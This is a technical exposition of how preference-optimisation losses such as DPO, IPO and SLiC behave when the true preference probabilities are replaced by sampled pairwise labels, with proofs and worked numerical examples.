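# Estimating Preference Optimisation Losses from Sampled Pairwise Labels

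## Preference labels, losses and what unbiasedness means

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons. A judge reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and training then makes responses like the chosen one more probable relative to those like the rejected one. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) say such data is appealing because people can often choose between two answers far more easily than they can give each a calibrated score. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model that scores each response, then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the separate reward model in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, DPO,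 trains the language model directly on the recorded choices, and many variants have followed.

The theory behind these methods mostly concerns quantities that nobody records, such as the share of all possible judges who would choose one response over another. The data contain only individual verdicts. Whether a loss computed from these verdicts is an unbiased estimate of the loss defined through the shares depends on the loss.

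### One comparison

Suppose a prompt asks for a one-sentence summary of a news story. Response y is short and plain, response y' is longer and more detailed, and one judge picks y.

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability π(y) to every possible response y. The distribution π is called a policy. The notation omits the prompt because the algebra below treats each prompt separately. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, typically a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The two responses being compared come from a pair distribution. In the simplest case, both are independent draws from a single distribution μ.

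The sampled label I(y,y') is 1 if the judge chose y and 0 otherwise. Because judges can disagree, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define the preference probability p(y≻y') as an average over judges, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y. If eight people in ten would choose the short summary, p(y≻y') = 0.8, and the label is a single draw that equals 1 with probability 0.8. The judge need not be human. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, define the same object as an oracle that returns 1 with probability p each time it is queried.

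The win rate p(y≻μ) is the average probability that y is preferred to a response drawn from μ. If μ produces only the two summaries, y and y', each half the time, and a response compared with itself counts as a tie worth 1/2, then y has a win rate of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, and y' has 0.35. With a realistic μ, the average includes a vast number of responses that the judge of this one pair never read.

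The losses in this literature act on the policy through one quantity, the margin:

h(y,y') = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − log[π(y')/π_ref(y')]

When π equals π_ref, every margin is zero. A positive margin means that training has raised the probability of y relative to y', but not necessarily that y has become more probable. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that both responses can lose probability while their ratio moves in the preferred direction.

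### Scores and the policy they imply

To say which policy training should reach, one needs a score for each response. The usual source of scores is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests, in which every response y has a reward r(y) and

p(y≻y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

is the logistic function. A preference probability of 0.8 corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, about 1.39. Only differences matter: as Rafailov and colleagues show, adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt changes neither the preference probabilities nor the best policy.

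The Bradley–Terry model can fit any preference probability strictly between 0 and 1 when there are only two responses, but with three it restricts which probabilities can occur together. Suppose people prefer y to y' with probability 0.8, and y' to a third response y'' with probability 0.8. The reward differences add up to log 16, so p(y≻y'') must be 16/17, or about 0.94, under the model. If the true probability is 0.8, no set of rewards fits, even though the ranking of the three responses is consistent. Wills and colleagues prove that rewards that fit the preferences exist if and only if the log-odds of preference sum to zero around every triangle of responses. Zhang and colleagues doubt that human preferences always meet even the weaker requirement of transitivity, under which anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

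Given scores, from this model or elsewhere, the standard objective trades a high average score against distance from the reference policy:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − τ KL(π‖π_ref)

Here E_π is the average over responses drawn from π, and KL(π‖π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] under π. The divergence is zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise. The regularisation strength τ > 0 sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues write it as β.

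This problem has a closed-form solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats as the key idea of DPO:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

The number Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) over all responses, and it makes the probabilities add to one. The proof takes a few lines. Divide J by τ and gather everything under one logarithm:

J(π)/τ = E_π[ log( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ) / π(y) ) ]

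The numerator inside the logarithm is Z times π_opt(y), so

J(π)/τ = log Z − KL(π‖π_opt)

Since log Z does not involve π, the objective is largest when the remaining divergence is zero, which happens only at π = π_opt.

Computing Z exactly for a language model is out of the question, because the sum runs over every possible text. The margin avoids the difficulty. When one takes the ratio of two responses' probabilities, Z cancels, and at the optimum

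h(y,y') = (r(y) − r(y'))/τ

A training method can therefore aim at the optimal policy by fitting margins pair by pair, but that policy depends heavily on the choice of score. Azar and colleagues propose using the win rate p(y≻μ) as the score, which needs no Bradley–Terry assumption. For the two summaries discussed earlier, with π_ref giving each a probability of one half and τ = 1, Bradley–Terry rewards give an optimal margin of 1.39 and a probability of 0.80 for the short summary. Using win rates as scores gives a margin of 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 and a probability of about 0.57. The two scores lead to quite different intended policies with the same judges and τ, so calling a loss unbiased means little unless the target is specified.

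### Three claims about a sampled loss

A regression-target loss measures how far the margin lies from a quantity built out of true preference probabilities or win rates. Nobody can compute it from the data. The sampled loss puts the recorded label where the unknown quantity stood. Someone who defends the substitution by calling the sampled loss "unbiased" could have any of these claims in mind:

(a) the sampled loss is an unbiased estimator of its own expected value;

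(b) that expected value equals the regression-target loss, up to a constant that is the same for every policy;

(c) the policy that minimises the sampled loss on the dataset in hand is the intended policy.

Claim (a) only restates the definition of an expected value. For example, with absolute error, |h − I|, and p = 0.8, the average loss over labels is 0.8(1 − h) + 0.2h = 0.8 − 0.6h for margins between 0 and 1. A random label gives an unbiased estimate of this average. But the average is lowest at h = 1, while the loss one might have hoped to estimate, |h − 0.8|, is lowest at h = 0.8, so minimising the average would give the wrong margin even with unlimited data.

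Claim (b) therefore needs a proof for each loss. Squared error supplies the simplest one. Fix a pair and a margin h, write p for p(y≻y'), and split the error in two:

h − I = (h − p) + (p − I)

Squaring gives (h − p)², a cross-term 2(h − p)(p − I), and (p − I)². On average over labels the cross-term vanishes, because I has mean p. The average of (p − I)² is the variance of a coin toss, p(1 − p). Hence

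E(h − I)² = (h − p)² + p(1 − p)

With p = 0.8 the added term is 0.16, whatever the margin:

| Margin h | Loss if I = 1 | Loss if I = 0 | Average over labels | (h − 0.8)² | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

The average loss on labels is lowest at 0.8, even though no single label equals 0.8. Over many pairs, the constant becomes the average of p(1 − p), which is the same for every policy as long as the distribution of pairs does not depend on the policy.

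Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) use a loss of this form in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*. They train a model to take a response y and produce a better one, y', and they fit τ times a margin for that model to p(y'≻y) − 1/2. Since y would score 1/2 against itself, the target is the gain from replacing y with y'. If a label replaces p(y'≻y), the identity applies with the same constant.

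The unbiasedness argument covers only targets that equal the label's mean for each pair. For the two summaries, the label has mean 0.8 but the difference in win rates is 0.3, so the equality that Azar and colleagues prove for win rates must come from averaging over pairs as well as labels. DPO's logistic loss also needs its own decomposition, which Pukdee and colleagues give as a constant plus a Kullback–Leibler term.

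### What a constant does to training

Training changes the policy's parameters in small steps against the gradient of the loss, the vector of its derivatives with respect to those parameters. Where claim (b) holds, the expected sampled loss and the regression-target loss differ by a constant, which has derivative zero, so they have the same gradient at every policy and the same minimiser.

A single step can still move the margin the wrong way. If the current margin h is 0.5, the derivative of (h − I)² with respect to h, which is 2(h − I), equals −1 when the label I is 1 and +1 when it is 0. On average, the step raises the margin towards 0.8 for four labels in five and lowers it for the fifth. The mean derivative, 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, equals the derivative of (h − 0.8)² at that point. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, relies on this principle and uses one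 example or a small batch for each step. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) explains why steps that descend only in expectation can still guide the parameters towards a minimum.

The noise remains as the margin approaches its target. At h = 0.8 the mean derivative is zero, but a label of 1 gives −0.4 and a label of 0 gives +1.6, so a procedure with fixed step sizes keeps fluctuating around the target. Shrinking the steps over time makes these fluctuations die out.

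The constant does appear in the reported loss. A policy with perfect margins would still have an average loss of 0.16 in this example, and 0.25 on pairs that split judges evenly, so a high loss may reflect disagreement among judges rather than a fault in the policy. Weak regularisation makes the constant larger. If the target is p/τ and the label enters as I/τ, the constant is p(1 − p)/τ², which is 16 for p = 0.8 and τ = 0.1.

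### A finite dataset

The proof of the squared-error identity assumed that the margin did not depend on the sampled label. This holds the first time a label is used in training, but not on later passes through the same data, because the policy has already moved towards that label. In the extreme case, the margin equals its one recorded label. The sampled loss is then 0, below the supposed minimum of 0.16, while the squared distance from the true value of 0.8 averages 0.16.

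*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* makes the corresponding distinction for stochastic gradient descent. The procedure minimises the expected loss when every step uses fresh examples from the true distribution, but minimises the average loss on a stored dataset when it draws repeatedly from that dataset. Claim (c) is about the minimum of this average loss.

The distance between the two minima depends on the number of labels. Given n independent labels for one pair and a margin free to take any value, squared error is smallest at the observed share of 1s. An appendix to *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) shows that, for noisy yes-or-no labels, the expected squared error of this share is p(1 − p)/n. The numerator is the label variance, which had no effect on the gradient but scales the error here. For p = 0.8, the expected squared error is 0.16 with one label, 0.04 with four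 and 0.01 with sixteen. Azar and colleagues use the same probability to point out that a few labels can easily all agree, which puts the estimate at 1. With three labels, the chance that all of them favour y is 0.8³, slightly more than half.

More labels reduce only part of the error. For DPO with neural networks whose scores stay within fixed limits, Wills and colleagues bound the gap between the trained policy's expected logistic loss and the lowest loss that any predictor of preferences could reach. Their bound is the sum of a term that shrinks as the network grows, an estimation error that shrinks with more data but can rise with network size, a term for imperfect optimisation, and a term from the triangle condition. This last term equals one twenty-fourth of the mean squared sum of log-odds around a random triangle of responses, and neither more labels nor a larger network reduces it.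 For three equally common responses where y beats y', y' beats y'' and y beats y'', each with probability 0.8, it is about 0.018.

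## IPO: one label in place of two win rates

Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) is the method that Azar and colleagues built on the win-rate score. For a single prompt, its objective is

maximise E_{y∼π}[p(y≻μ)] − τ KL(π‖π_ref)

The first term is the chance that a response from the trained policy π beats a response from μ, the distribution behind the compared pairs. It equals 1/2 when π = μ. The objective belongs to a family that applies a non-decreasing function Ψ to each preference probability before averaging. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the optimal policy is the one that RLHF and DPO aim at. IPO is named for its choice of Ψ, the identity. Log-odds grow without limit as a preference probability approaches 1, so when judges are nearly unanimous they can outweigh the regularisation however large τ is. Win rates stay between 0 and 1, so no optimal margin under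 IPO can exceed 1/τ.

A developer could optimise this objective by reinforcement learning, with p(y≻μ) as the reward, but would also have to estimate a win rate for whatever the policy generates. Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid both the reinforcement learning and the estimation, so they looked for a loss that needs only stored pairs.

### From the objective to a regression

Write π* for the policy that maximises this objective. With the win rate as the score, the optimal margin from the previous section becomes

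h(y,y') = [p(y≻μ) − p(y'≻μ)]/τ at π = π*

There is one such equation for every pair of responses, and π* satisfies them all. Squaring the error in each equation and averaging over pairs from μ gives the regression-target loss:

L(π) = E_{y,y'∼μ} ( h(y,y') − [p(y≻μ) − p(y'≻μ)]/τ )²

L is zero at π* and cannot go lower. But every term contains two unknown win rates. The sampled loss puts a single recorded label in their place:

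S(π) = E_{y,y'∼μ} ( h(y,y') − I(y,y')/τ )²

S averages over labels as well as pairs. Azar and colleagues state in Proposition 3 that L and S differ only by a constant that does not depend on π. This is claim (b) from the previous section, applied to IPO.

### Why the substitution looks wrong

Azar and colleagues rightly call the equivalence "not completely trivial". The squared-error identity applies only when the target equals the label's mean, and here the two can differ widely. For example, two responses might each have a win rate of 0.6 although judges prefer one to the other with probability 0.8. The target margin for that pair is 0, but the label's mean is 0.8.

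Swapping the two responses also changes the sign of both the margin and the win-rate difference, but it changes the label's mean from p(y≻y') to 1 − p(y≻y'). The label's means for the two orders therefore add up to 1, while the margins add up to 0. A response paired with itself has margin 0 but a label mean of 1/2, with ties counted as 1/2. S therefore fits margins to a target that no policy's margins can equal.

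The substitution works because y' is a random opponent drawn from μ. Averaged over y', the label I(y,y') has mean p(y≻μ), the win rate of y. Averaged over y with y' fixed, 1 − I(y,y') has mean p(y'≻μ). One label therefore carries information about both win rates, provided the two responses can be handled separately in the loss.

### The proof

The argument rests on two conditions:

(i) y and y' are independent draws from the same distribution μ;

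(ii) the margin is a difference, h(y,y') = u(y) − u(y'), where u(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

Write w(y) for the win rate p(y≻μ). Expanding both squares gives

L = E[h²] − (2/τ) E[h·(w(y) − w(y'))] + (1/τ²) E[(w(y) − w(y'))²]

S = E[h²] − (2/τ) E[h·I] + (1/τ²) E[I²]

The first terms are identical. The last terms contain no π, because neither the preferences nor μ depend on the policy. It remains to show that the two cross-terms agree:

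E[h·I] = E[h·(w(y) − w(y'))]

Take the right-hand side first. Condition (ii) allows the product to be multiplied out:

E[u(y)w(y)] + E[u(y')w(y')] − E[u(y)w(y')] − E[u(y')w(y)]

Condition (i) now does three jobs. Since y and y' have the same distribution, the first two terms are equal. Since they are independent, each of the other two is a product of averages, E[u]·E[w]. And the average win rate E[w] is 1/2, because it is the chance that one draw from μ beats another, and neither draw has an advantage. The right-hand side becomes

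2E[u(y)w(y)] − E[u(y)] = E[(2w(y) − 1)u(y)]

On the left-hand side, condition (ii) again separates the responses:

E[h·I] = E[u(y)·I] − E[u(y')·I]

For the first term, hold y fixed and average over y' and the judge. By condition (i), knowing y does not change the distribution of y', so the label averages w(y) and the term is E[u(y)w(y)]. For the second term, hold y' fixed and average over y. By condition (i) once more, y still follows μ, and the chance that it beats y' is 1 − w(y'). The second term is therefore E[u(y')(1 − w(y'))]. Since y and y' have the same distribution, the difference is

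E[u(y)w(y)] − E[u(y)(1 − w(y))] = E[(2w(y) − 1)u(y)]

which matches the right-hand side and completes the proof.

The proof assumes neither the Bradley–Terry model nor transitivity. It does need p(y≻y') + p(y'≻y) = 1, with 1/2 for a response against itself. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) includes this condition in its definition of a preference matrix. A judge who tends to pick whichever response comes first would violate this requirement.

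If condition (ii) fails and the margin can take any value for each ordered pair, the simple squared-error identity applies pair by pair, and the minimiser is p(y≻y')/τ. The self-improvement model of Choi and colleagues has this kind of freedom because it has a separate set of margins for every starting response, so it can fit pairwise probabilities directly. If condition (i) fails, the label no longer averages to a win rate against μ, and pairs from any other scheme need a separate argument.

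### Three responses, worked through

Let μ and π_ref be uniform over three responses A, B and C, let τ = 1, and suppose p(A≻B) = 0.8, p(A≻C) = 0.6 and p(B≻C) = 0.7. The win rates are

- A: (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.633
- B: (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.7)/3 = 0.467
- C: (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5)/3 = 0.400

The target margin for A against B is therefore 0.167. The A–B comparison alone suggests a larger figure. If one fits a margin h to the label means in both orders, 0.8 for A–B and 0.2 for B–A, the sum (h − 0.8)² + (−h − 0.2)² is lowest at h = 0.3, which is p(A≻B) − 1/2. When A and B are the only responses, 0.3 is also the difference in their win rates, whatever μ is. The third response makes the two figures diverge:

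| Pair | p − 1/2 | Win-rate difference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.300 | 0.167 | 0.133 |
| B–C | 0.200 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| A–C | 0.100 | 0.233 | −0.133 |

Every policy's margins satisfy h(A,B) + h(B,C) = h(A,C). The pairwise figures do not, since 0.3 + 0.2 is 0.5 and the A–C figure is only 0.1. Least squares spreads the discrepancy of 0.4 equally over the three pairs. B does better against C than A does, and this counts in B's favour even in the A–B margin. The optimal policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.379, 0.321 and 0.300.

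At π_ref every margin is zero. L is then the mean squared target over the nine equally likely ordered pairs, 2 × (0.167² + 0.233² + 0.067²)/9 = 0.0193. S is the mean of I², which equals the mean of I, or 0.5. At the optimum L is 0 and S is 0.4807, so both losses have fallen by 0.0193. The same gap separates them at any other policy, for example one that fits the A–B comparison at 0.3 and leaves B and C level:

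| Policy | L | S | S − L |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0.01926 | 0.50000 | 0.48074 |
| h(A,B) = h(A,C) = 0.3, h(B,C) = 0 | 0.00593 | 0.48667 | 0.48074 |
| π* | 0.00000 | 0.48074 | 0.48074 |

The sampled loss therefore has a floor well above zero. In this example, perfect training lowers it by less than 4 per cent of its initial value. In general, S starts at 1/(2τ²) when training begins from π_ref, and it can fall by at most 2/τ² times the variance of the win rates under μ. The largest fractional fall is four times this variance, whatever the value of τ. Even if all judges agreed on one strict ranking of very many equally likely responses, the win rates would spread evenly between 0 and 1 with variance 1/12, and the loss would fall by only a third. A nearly flat loss curve is thus poor evidence that IPO has failed to learn.

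### Least squares as a projection

The adjustment in the A, B, C example is an instance of an older ranking method. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, rank items such as films from incomplete and uneven comparisons. They arrange the comparisons in a table whose entries change sign when the two items swap places, then find the scores whose differences are closest to the table in weighted squared error. Tables made of score differences form a linear subspace of all such tables, so the best fit is the orthogonal projection onto that subspace.

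Each IPO margin is a difference of scores, u(y) − u(y'). If the policy can give each response any positive probability, these margins fill the whole subspace of score differences. Minimising the expected IPO loss projects the table with entries [p(y≻y') − 1/2]/τ onto this subspace, weighting each pair by μ(y)μ(y'). The label also contains a constant 1/2 and the judge's random deviation from p, but neither affects the fit. The constant cancels because the margin changes sign when y and y' are swapped, and the deviation averages to zero.

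*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula for the projection with equal weights. Each entry of the projected table is a difference between two row averages, and the remainder is a cyclic component, orthogonal to every table of score differences. The average of p(y≻y') − 1/2 along the row for y is w(y) − 1/2, so the projection gives exactly IPO's win-rate differences. With unequal μ, the row averages are weighted by μ. Proposition 3 is then a form of Pythagoras' theorem. The squared distance from any point in the subspace to a given point outside it is the squared distance to the outside point's projection plus a constant.

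In the example, the cyclic component consists of gaps of 0.133 from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. The preferences contain no cycle, since A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. A cyclic component appears whenever the strength of the preference for A over C differs from the sum of the strengths for A over B and B over C. Jiang and colleagues use the size of the cyclic component to check whether a single ranking describes the data. Here the table's mean squared entry is 0.031, of which scores can express 0.019 and the cyclic component accounts for the other 0.012.

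The projection also explains the loss floor of 0.481. Random labels contribute 0.219, the average of p(1 − p) over the nine ordered pairs. The constant 1/2 contributes its square, 0.250, and the cyclic component contributes 0.012. Averaging many judges' verdicts on each pair would reduce only the 0.219 from random labels.

Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case. Suppose rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, each with probability 0.8. Under uniform μ every win rate is 1/2, all the targets are zero, and the IPO optimum is π_ref for every τ. S is at its minimum from the first step, so training cannot lower it, however consistently judges decide each pair. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same observation about Elo, the chess rating system, which gives all three equal ratings and so predicts an even contest for every pair. Treating the three as equal is correct for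 IPO's objective, because no choice does better than another against an opponent who mixes them evenly.

### The pair distribution is part of the target

If μ produces rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper's win rate rises to 0.575 and scissors' falls to 0.425, so the IPO optimum favours paper. Chen and colleagues describe the objective as a game in which the policy earns its payoff against a fixed opponent strategy μ, and paper does best here because the opponent plays rock most often.

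The choice of μ can reverse a ranking. In the A, B, C example, suppose μ puts probability 0.1 on A, 0.1 on B and 0.8 on C. The win rates become 0.61 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.47 for C. Starting from a uniform π_ref, IPO now makes B more probable than A, although four judges in five prefer A to B and A also beats C. Chen and colleagues prove that for every fixed μ, there are preferences under which some response beats all others head to head but IPO does not rank it first.

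They also identify a condition, which they call strong transitivity, under which the ranking is safe for any μ. It requires that whenever i ranks above j and j above k, the preference for i over k is at least as strong as both the preference for i over j and the preference for j over k. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this condition. The A, B, C preferences do not, because p(A≻C) = 0.6 is lower than p(A≻B) = 0.8.

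Choi and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in a small simulation with 10,000 labelled pairs per dataset. Of their three responses, y₂ beats both others, and y₀ beats the weak response y₁ with probability 0.99. The policy trained with IPO favoured y₂ when μ was uniform, but favoured y₀ when μ put probability 0.7 on y₁. The win rates predict this switch, since y₂ has 0.65 and y₀ has 0.60 in the first case, while y₂ has about 0.71 and y₀ about 0.81 in the second. The policy trained with DPO switched in the same way. Proposition 3 holds for both datasets, but the labels estimate a different loss in each.

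### Using each pair in both orders

Preference datasets usually store a chosen response y_w and a rejected one y_l. Such a record supplies two terms for the sampled loss: the pair (y_w, y_l) with label 1, and the pair (y_l, y_w) with label 0. Write h for h(y_w,y_l). The margin in the reverse order is −h, whose square is also h², so the average of the two terms is

½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

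Dropping the constant leaves the form that practitioners use:

average over the dataset of ( h(y_w,y_l) − 1/(2τ) )²

Azar and colleagues multiply this by an extra factor τ, which the restatement in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) omits. The factor scales the gradient but does not change the minimiser.

For the A, B, C example, the practical loss starts at 0.25 and has a floor of 0.2307. The drop is again 0.0193, because using both orders removes only the constant 0.25.

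Azar and colleagues note that exploiting the symmetry reduces variance. To see why, suppose training used each record in only one order, chosen by coin toss. The derivative with respect to h would be 2h − 2/τ in one order and 2h in the other. Each value is 1/τ away from their average, 2h − 1/τ, so the coin toss adds variance of 1/τ² but no information about the judge. Using both orders gives the average itself and removes this added variance. For a pair with p = 0.8 and τ = 1, the variance of the derivative falls from 1.64 to 0.64, and for any p it falls by at least half. The second order requires no new label and no extra pass through the model, since its margin is the first margin with the sign reversed.

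The winner's target is 1/(2τ), but the 2 is easy to lose. Using I to estimate the win rate of y and 1 − I to estimate that of y' gives a target of [I − (1 − I)]/τ, which is 1/τ for the winner. This is wrong because both estimates come from the same label. For a fixed y, 1 − I averages 1 − w(y), whereas the win rate of an independent opponent averages 1/2. With the wrong target, the average loss for a single pair is lowest at (2p − 1)/τ, twice the correct pairwise figure, and every margin of the trained policy is twice as large as intended, as if τ had been halved. Applying S directly to a file that always lists the winner first, so that every label is 1, produces the same doubling.

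Chen and colleagues confirm the result by a route that never mentions L. They start from the practical loss, with preference probabilities as weights, and set its derivative with respect to each response's log-ratio to zero. In the notation used here, the resulting equations reduce to

u(y) − E_μ[u] = [w(y) − 1/2]/τ

A response's log-ratio equals the average log-ratio plus (win rate − 1/2)/τ. Subtracting this equation for y' from the same equation for y gives the IPO margin.

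### When the minimum is unique

Theorem 2 of Azar and colleagues gives a condition under which only one policy minimises L, which an equality between losses does not guarantee. If μ and π_ref have the same support, meaning that they give positive probability to the same set of responses, then π* is the only local or global minimum of L among policies with that support.

The proof describes a policy by one number s(y) per response, its logit, with π(y) proportional to exp(s(y)). The margin is then s(y) − s(y') plus a term that depends only on π_ref, so L is a quadratic function of the logits. Its second-order part is

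Σ μ(y)μ(y')(s(y) − s(y'))², summed over all pairs

This is never negative, so L is convex and every local minimum is global. It is zero only when all the logits are equal, so the loss is flat only along the direction that adds the same number to every logit. Normalisation cancels that change, so the policy stays the same. Chen and colleagues express the same fact through a graph that links two responses whenever the data can compare them. The minimum is unique if the graph is connected.

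By Proposition 3, the sampled loss has the same unique minimum in expectation. On a finite dataset the minimum may not be unique, because the responses may split into groups that no pair connects. The loss then does not determine the probability of one group relative to another. The theorem also assumes that training can set each logit freely, as in the small bandit experiments of Azar and colleagues. A language model computes all its logits from shared parameters, and the loss may not be convex in those parameters.

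Azar and colleagues illustrate the support condition with three responses. Let π_ref be uniform over y₁, y₂ and y₃, and let μ choose y₁ or y₂ with probability 1/2 each and never y₃. Suppose also that p(y₁≻y₂) = 0.8 and τ = 1, so that the win rates of y₁ and y₂ differ by 0.3. Then

L(π) = ½(0.3 − log[π(y₁)/π(y₂)])²

Azar and colleagues write 2 in place of the ½, which doesn't change the minimisers. L is zero whenever π(y₁) is e^0.3, or about 1.35, times π(y₂), and the probability of y₃ can be any value below 1. For example, a policy that produces y₃ 99 per cent of the time has zero loss if it divides the remaining 1 per cent in that ratio. If judges would reject y₃ nine times in ten against either of the others, the IPO objective would give it a probability of about 0.25.

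*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this criticism in general, arguing that the IPO loss limits how far the ratio of two responses' probabilities can drift from the reference, but not how far each probability can. When the supports match and μ compares all the responses, the ratios determine the whole policy, so the criticism does not apply at the optimum. It applies in full in the three-response example, even though Proposition 3 still holds there and the labels give an unbiased estimate of L up to a constant.

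## DPO and the hinge loss: which losses recover the preference probability

IPO's equality between sampled and intended loss needs two independent draws from the same distribution. DPO's equality holds for one pair at a time, so it does not matter how the responses came to be paired. For a record with winner y_w and loser y_l, DPO's loss is −log σ(τh(y_w,y_l)). Fix a pair in the order y, y' and write q = σ(τh(y,y')), the probability of y beating y' that the policy's margin implies. Reversing the order turns q into 1 − q, so the loss on one label is

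−I log q − (1 − I) log(1 − q)

The label appears only as a multiplier. Averaging over judges therefore puts p in its place:

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = KL(p‖q) + H(p)

The left side is the cross-entropy between p and q. On the right, KL(p‖q) is the divergence between Bernoulli distributions with those probabilities, and H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of a judge's verdict. The entropy does not depend on the policy. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) takes the same steps for a version of the loss without a reference policy.

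For the two summaries, with p = 0.8, the average loss starts at log 2, or 0.693, when the policy equals π_ref. It reaches its minimum, the entropy of 0.500, at τh = log 4. The equality still holds after averaging over any fixed distribution of pairs, even one that always pairs a human-written response with a generated one.

Azar and colleagues write DPO's expected loss with only the first of the two terms, averaged over ordered pairs. Both orders of a pair are equally likely under their sampling, so their expression is half the cross-entropy and has the same minimiser.

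### The hinge loss keeps the winner and loses the probability

SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) is a method from 2023 that pushes the winner's margin up to a threshold and then stops. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, write its preference term as max(0, 1 − βh(y_w,y_l)), the hinge loss from support vector machines. The original method also has a supervised term, which they leave out. With β = 1, the average loss on one pair is

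p max(0, 1 − h) + (1 − p) max(0, 1 + h)

Between h = −1 and h = 1, the expected hinge loss is 1 − (2p − 1)h, a straight line that falls as h increases whenever p exceeds one half. Beyond h = 1, the loss is (1 − p)(1 + h), which rises with h. The minimum is therefore at h = 1 for both p = 0.7 and p = 0.9, so the trained margin does not distinguish the two probabilities, although the minimum loss is 0.6 for the first and 0.2 for the second.

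The margin that minimises the average hinge loss shows only which response most judges prefer, and label noise doesn't cause this limitation. The sampled hinge loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss computed by weighting the two terms using the exact value of p, so knowing p would give the same average loss and the same margin.

### The rule for Bregman losses

The squared-error identity and DPO's decomposition are two cases of one result. Take a convex function φ on the interval from 0 to 1. Its Bregman divergence,

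D(p,q) = φ(p) − φ(q) − φ'(q)(p − q)

is the height of the curve at p above the tangent drawn at q. It is never negative, and if φ is strictly convex it is zero only when q = p. Now put a random label I with mean p in place of p and average:

E D(I,q) = E φ(I) − φ(q) − φ'(q)(p − q) = D(p,q) + [E φ(I) − φ(p)]

The label appears in φ(I), which does not involve q, and in a linear term, whose expectation depends only on the label's mean. The bracketed term is a constant that does not depend on the policy. Choosing φ(t) = t² gives squared error with constant p(1 − p), and choosing φ(t) = t log t + (1 − t) log(1 − t) gives the log loss with constant H(p).

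Statisticians call a loss proper if reporting the true probability minimises its average, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher average. Conversely, for any proper loss, the excess of the average loss over its minimum is a Bregman divergence. For a fixed report q, the average loss is a straight line in p, because p only weights the losses for the two possible labels. Properness means that at p = q no other report's line lies lower. The lowest attainable average loss, plotted against p, is therefore a concave curve that each line touches at its own q. The gap between a line and the curve is the Bregman divergence with φ equal to the negative of the curve. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) draws this tangent-line picture for scores, where higher is better and the curve is convex. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves both directions and credits McCarthy (1956),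 Savage (1971), and Gneiting and Raftery (2007).

For the hinge loss, the lowest attainable average is 2 min(p, 1 − p), which plots as two straight segments that meet at p = 1/2. At any fixed margin, the average loss is a straight line in p. One margin's line coincides with the whole segment from 1/2 to 1, so that margin minimises the average loss for every probability in that range.

### A family of losses on the margin

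Tang and colleagues place DPO, IPO and SLiC in a single family. Each method applies some function f to z = βh for the winner, and each f comes from the literature on classifying examples into two classes. For a pair considered alone, the best z satisfies p f'(z) = (1 − p) f'(−z) wherever f is smooth. Solving this for the six functions that they list, and treating the hinge separately, gives:

| Loss | f(z) | Best z when p > 1/2 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
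|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | log[p/(1 − p)] | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | 2p − 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | ½ log[p/(1 − p)] | 0.42 | 1.10 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | 2p − 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | log[p/(1 − p)] | 0.85 | 2.20 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

IPO's practical loss corresponds to β = 2τ. For every loss except the hinge, we can recover p from the fitted margin. Tang and colleagues cite a weaker general guarantee that if f is convex and smooth, with a negative slope at zero, the best z has the same sign as p − 1/2.

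The Savage loss passes the test although it is not convex. It is the squared error (I − q)², where q = σ(z), so it never exceeds 1. Its curve must therefore flatten out as the margin becomes more negative. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves in a more general setting that preference optimisation does not need a loss that is convex in the margin.

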